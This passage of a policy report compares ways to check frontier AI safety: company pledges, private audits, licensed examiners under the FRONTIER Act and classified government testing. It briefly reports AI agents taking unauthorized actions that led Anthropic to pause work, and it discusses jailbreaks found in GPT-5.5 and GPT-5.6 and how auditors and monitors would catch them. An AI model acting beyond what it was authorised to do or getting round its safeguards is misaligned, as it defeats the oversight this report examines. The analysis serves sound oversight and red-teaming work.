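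Critics reply that a condition gives no assurance if a company drops it once it would restrict what the company does. When safeguards require little sacrifice, a responsible company would probably adopt them without a promise. The promise matters when keeping it requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic removed it less than nine months before reaching a threshold at which it might have required a very large one. After reading the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not unilaterally slow frontier AI development and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He also found that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, which is what the threshold is meant to guard against. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the company's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and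 Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

Anthropic has paused some work since dropping the commitment. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company was pausing some training and evaluations, and Anthropic later delayed its next model by six weeks. This is good evidence that it will slow its work for safety without being forced to. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because nobody outside the company could have known in advance what would make Anthropic pause, or what it would have to show before resuming.

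Williams and Freund first reacted to version 3 rather negatively, but later came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest account of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and relied on the exception for rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

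Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Russian news outlet RBC's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026) reports that they include a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a new frontier model. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone was that it would lose its place to other developers, which would not happen if they all had to wait. A compulsory pause of fixed length would also be easier to check than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, because an inspector would need to know only when training and the pause ended, not whether the safeguards were good enough. Developers might still dispute when training ended.

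## Proposals for auditors, licensed examiners and government testing

METR and AISI could examine only what developers chose to show them, and neither could delay a release. Three kinds of proposal would strengthen outside checks. Developers could hire private auditors, as companies hire accountants to audit their books. Governments could license private examiners and require the largest developers to use them. Or public agencies could test the models themselves. The table uses the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, as its example of licensing, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 as its example of government testing.

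| | Private audit | Licensed examiners | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A firm or nonprofit that the developer chooses | A private organisation with a federal licence, which the developer chooses | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other federal agencies |
| Whose standard | The developer's own framework; in fuller audits, also regulations and industry practice | The bill's definition of acceptable risk | A classified benchmark of hacking ability |
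| Access | Whatever the contract allows | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The model, for up to 30 days before the first partners get it |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The government |
| Does failure stop a release? | No | Only if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Not under the order, which creates no licensing power |
| Status in late 2026 | Voluntary, with a few examples | A House bill, sent to committees in July | In force, but the government has not published the details |

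### Private audits

The most modest proposal is the compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. A company that wants one has six things to decide:

- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer can consider
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
- what the company tells outsiders about the review
- how the findings affect development and deployment
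- when the reviews take place

For each of these, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. The choices affect one another. If a company opens all its records to the reviewer but keeps the findings secret, its board learns whether staff followed the rules, but the public doesn't. Publishing all the findings doesn't make up for a shallow check in which the reviewer saw only a few documents. Timing matters most for a release condition, because a reviewer who discovers a missing safeguard after the launch is too late to delay the release.

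Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also list three drawbacks: the risk of leaking sensitive information, the expense, and damage to the company's reputation. They think practices from other industries can reduce all three. Some risk to reputation is useful, though, because it gives the company more reason to avoid a bad review.

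A compliance review can't make up for a weak framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors would verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and the best practice in the industry. An audit would cover the whole organisation, including models that only staff use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. Because audits differ so much in depth, the paper grades them by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

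| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | All frontier developers, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks more generally, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
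| AAL-3 | The same for the full range of systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |

AAL-1, the recommended baseline, corresponds to the best current practice, so meeting it would require most developers to do what a few already do. METR's November study of Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because METR used extensive non-public data, but it covered only one kind of risk. AAL-4 is a very high standard. The auditor would have to rule out, for example, the possibility that a company gave it a safer version of the model than the one customers use.

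Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. This would suit safeguards particularly well, because a developer that changed the configuration an auditor had approved could no longer cite the approval.

To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, so that audits stay independent. A separate body would audit the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American accounting firms. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who are among the people who know this work best. Their organisations could also get more auditing work if the proposal succeeds.

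Developers have described a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. Assessors can confirm the developer's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply skills the developer lacks. To confirm results, they might rerun tests, review the tests' design, or check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Forum suggests repeating a test when a model falls just below a danger threshold, because a second opinion is most useful there.

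In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply the assessors look. That makes sense when a company is short of biologists, but it works badly for confirming results, because a company whose model has narrowly passed has a reason not to ask for a second test.

In August 2025, the Forum also found that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards made their results difficult to compare. This concern is harder to address, because an accreditation scheme, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would help customers identify competent auditors but wouldn't train new ones. Growth in the industry could lower quality at first if new firms promise audits they don't have the staff to perform.

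American developers can still decline an audit. SB 53 requires them only to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. The EU's code goes further but allows exceptions.

### Licensed examiners

The federal bills of 2026 would require the largest developers to be assessed by independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. The idea reached Congress on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Fathom, a group that has promoted IVOs for two years, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Virginia had already ordered a study of IVOs and Connecticut had authorised a voluntary trial.

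The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require two separate checks, one of compliance and one of adequacy. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to report whether they had substantially followed their own frameworks. Very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to retain an IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level for both internally used and released models.

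An IVO would have much stronger rights than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer must provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO must describe in its report any limits on what it saw. The IVO sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't approve the text first. The developer then publishes a redacted copy. If officials think the developer has removed too much, they can have the department review the redactions.

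This access increases the risk of leaks. The bill lets developers impose only narrow security rules on IVOs. Compliance auditors may face stricter ones, including a ban on taking notes, which would protect secrets but make it harder to audit a company with thousands of pages of records.

The bill replaces the developer's standard with a statutory one. Risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This could permit a great deal. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits a year, and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion. Read as a simple cost-benefit test, the definition would accept any annual chance of catastrophe below 5%:

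$50 billion / $1,000 billion = 5%

The figures are invented. The Commerce Department could prevent such a reading when it sets minimum requirements for assessments, and it would also review each IVO's proposed methods before granting a licence. Still, the definition allows more risk for a more profitable model, and most people would probably not accept a 5% annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

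### When the developer pays the examiner

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps because the companies they assess pay them. The FRONTIER Act bans paying the annual compliance auditors fees that depend on the result, and tells the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. But an auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next time.

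An example shows how strong the temptation could be. Suppose an IVO has three clients that each pay $10 million a year, and a harsh report gives it a 30% chance of losing the client. Honesty then costs it $3 million a year on average. If it writes a lenient report and the department finds out, it loses its licence and all $30 million. With r as the chance of being found out, honesty pays only if

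r × 30 > 3, so r > 10%

The bill requires the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have unacceptable risks. An IVO can keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which rewards candour. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might go undetected for years. The bill also largely protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

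Pooled funding would more directly reduce examiners' incentive to go easy on the developers who pay them. Anthropic proposed it in June, along with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the examiners, an examiner would not lose work by writing a harsh report.

The bill's requirement that IVOs show they are independent of the AI industry could also make qualified testers hard to find, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for AI companies or under contract to them. The bill would let IVOs subcontract specialised work, and a federal watchdog would report every year on whether there are enough IVOs. The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first available IVO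 to hire one, so they might not have to hire one until 18 months or more after the bill became law.

### Who can stop a model

A failed assessment would not by itself stop a release under the FRONTIER Act. The developer would have 14 days to document its response, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that response was enough. Sexton objects that neither the act nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

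The exception is when an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Each violation of an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

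On 16 October, Politico published a rival proposal, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its terms.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies the examiners | The Commerce Department licenses them and can revoke the licence | They register with the department and certify themselves |
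| Who can raise the standards | The department, by regulation | Only Congress |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the department persuades it |
| What the court does | Reviews the order afterwards | Decides every question "without deference" to the department or the examiners |
| State laws such as SB 53 | Overridden | Overridden |

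The lack of licensing makes the payment problem worse. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In the example above, the IVO would risk much less by being lenient if it had no licence to lose.

The court procedure is easier to defend. Anthropic had already seen the executive branch shut down Fable 5 without explaining its concern, and a judge would have demanded an explanation. But a court may be slow when a danger is imminent, and the draft requires it to consider the harm of blocking a model but not, as Nathan Calvin of Encode notes, the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim, who is generally very critical, says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

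Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz replies that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill.

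OpenAI and Anthropic have almost swapped positions on this subject. In June, by Fathom's account, Anthropic wanted licensed evaluators and a government that could block or deter the release of a model they found unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI wanted developers to choose their own auditors and would have given the government only an advisory role. By mid-September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. A month later, the leaked draft showed Anthropic proposing unlicensed examiners and a process that would make it harder to block a model. A company risks little by supporting a bill that is still in committee, so OpenAI's new position would mean more if it held during a vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill between its introduction and September.

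### Government testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers to let it examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to their first trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or clearance.

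Secrecy helps because developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, and the agencies already know how to protect secrets. But it also means nobody outside can tell whether the test is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the work. These centres have secure facilities and the right experts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

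The administration finished the framework for this testing in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safeguard checks because the UK's AISI needed early access from an American company to find the jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

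The US body closest to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers can submit models to it before release, and it has tested some OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Fable 5. Its budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic assessment. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, repeating OpenAI's 700,000-hour search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would use almost a tenth of that budget. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, a figure that also appeared in the original draft of the Great American AI Act.

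OpenAI had promised to have government agencies test GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public account of a US government review. A model that broke a current browser and operating system would probably count as a covered frontier model, but the threshold is classified. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it suspected the model was Critical, so a review that used the full 30 days would have had to begin before that announcement.

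The order creates no power to block a model, but the government has influenced releases in other ways. It asked OpenAI to begin GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, and it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Sexton argues that the withdrawal did not follow from a systematic evaluation. It came after Amazon contacted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of War at the time. Officials may have acted in good faith, but a developer could not have known in advance what standard it had to meet.

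This is the main argument for keeping release decisions away from politicians. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this, because its emergency orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have to give written reasons and defend them. But the Secretary is a political appointee, and the government might still use export controls by citing another reason.

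Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the most powerful models to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could no longer skip the test, but delay would become a more serious problem. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, notes that AI companies release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years.

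The White House continued its cooperative approach on 29 September, when it announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

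In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. In mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. They had not announced one then.

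All the developers would pay for a body modeled on FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, so none could take its business elsewhere. It could also offer higher salaries than a government agency can. Brokerage firms have to obey FINRA because the law requires most of them to join. Without a similar law, an AI standards body could not force developers to accept its decisions. The companies that funded it might also agree on standards that they could all meet easily, or that smaller rivals could not meet.

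Elon Musk wants AI companies, including several Chinese ones, to test one another's models. Competitors have the expertise and would try hard to find faults. But they would also learn about unreleased products and might exaggerate any problem they found.

### One condition under all three designs

A developer might promise "no universal jailbreak in the released version" of its next model. Testing can't prove that none exists, but it could check a narrower condition, such as that an expert team fails to find one after spending 40 hours attacking the exact configuration the developer will release.

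A private auditor would first check whether the promise is in the developer's framework. If the developer made it only in a blog post, a compliance review might not cover it. If it is in the framework, the auditor can compare the configuration that the team attacked with the one that customers received. For GPT-5.5, that comparison would have been enough to report a failure, because AISI never verified the final configuration. At AAL-1, the auditor might have to rely on the company's statement about which version it released. At AAL-2, the auditor could check internal records. At either level, the finding would go to the company, which could decide whether to publish it, and the model would stay on the market.

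The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit to be published, but the audit might come too late to matter. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra within seven months, so one audit could cover four models, three of which had already been replaced.

An IVO could attack the model itself, but a successful jailbreak would not automatically count as a failure. The IVO would have to decide whether the model's benefits still outweighed the added risk, and it could reasonably conclude that they did if monitors caught most of the people who used the jailbreak. It might not test the model before launch, because the bill requires a report only every six months.

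If the IVO found the jailbreak after the launch and decided that its last assessment was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this. The developer would then have seven days to answer, the IVO another seven to give its opinion, and the developer seven more to send both to the Commerce Department. Customers could use the model throughout those 28 days. The process would be much faster if the jailbreak created an imminent catastrophic risk, which is more plausible for Astra than for a weaker model. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would then still have to persuade a judge.

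The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 would probably miss the jailbreak, because they measure how well a model can hack, not how well its safeguards work. A government could check the condition within the 30 days, since five experts can do 40 hours of work in one day, and would have time to repeat the attack after each fix. But if the condition had applied to GPT-5.6, in which AISI kept finding jailbreaks, an agency with the power to enforce it might have had to delay the release indefinitely.
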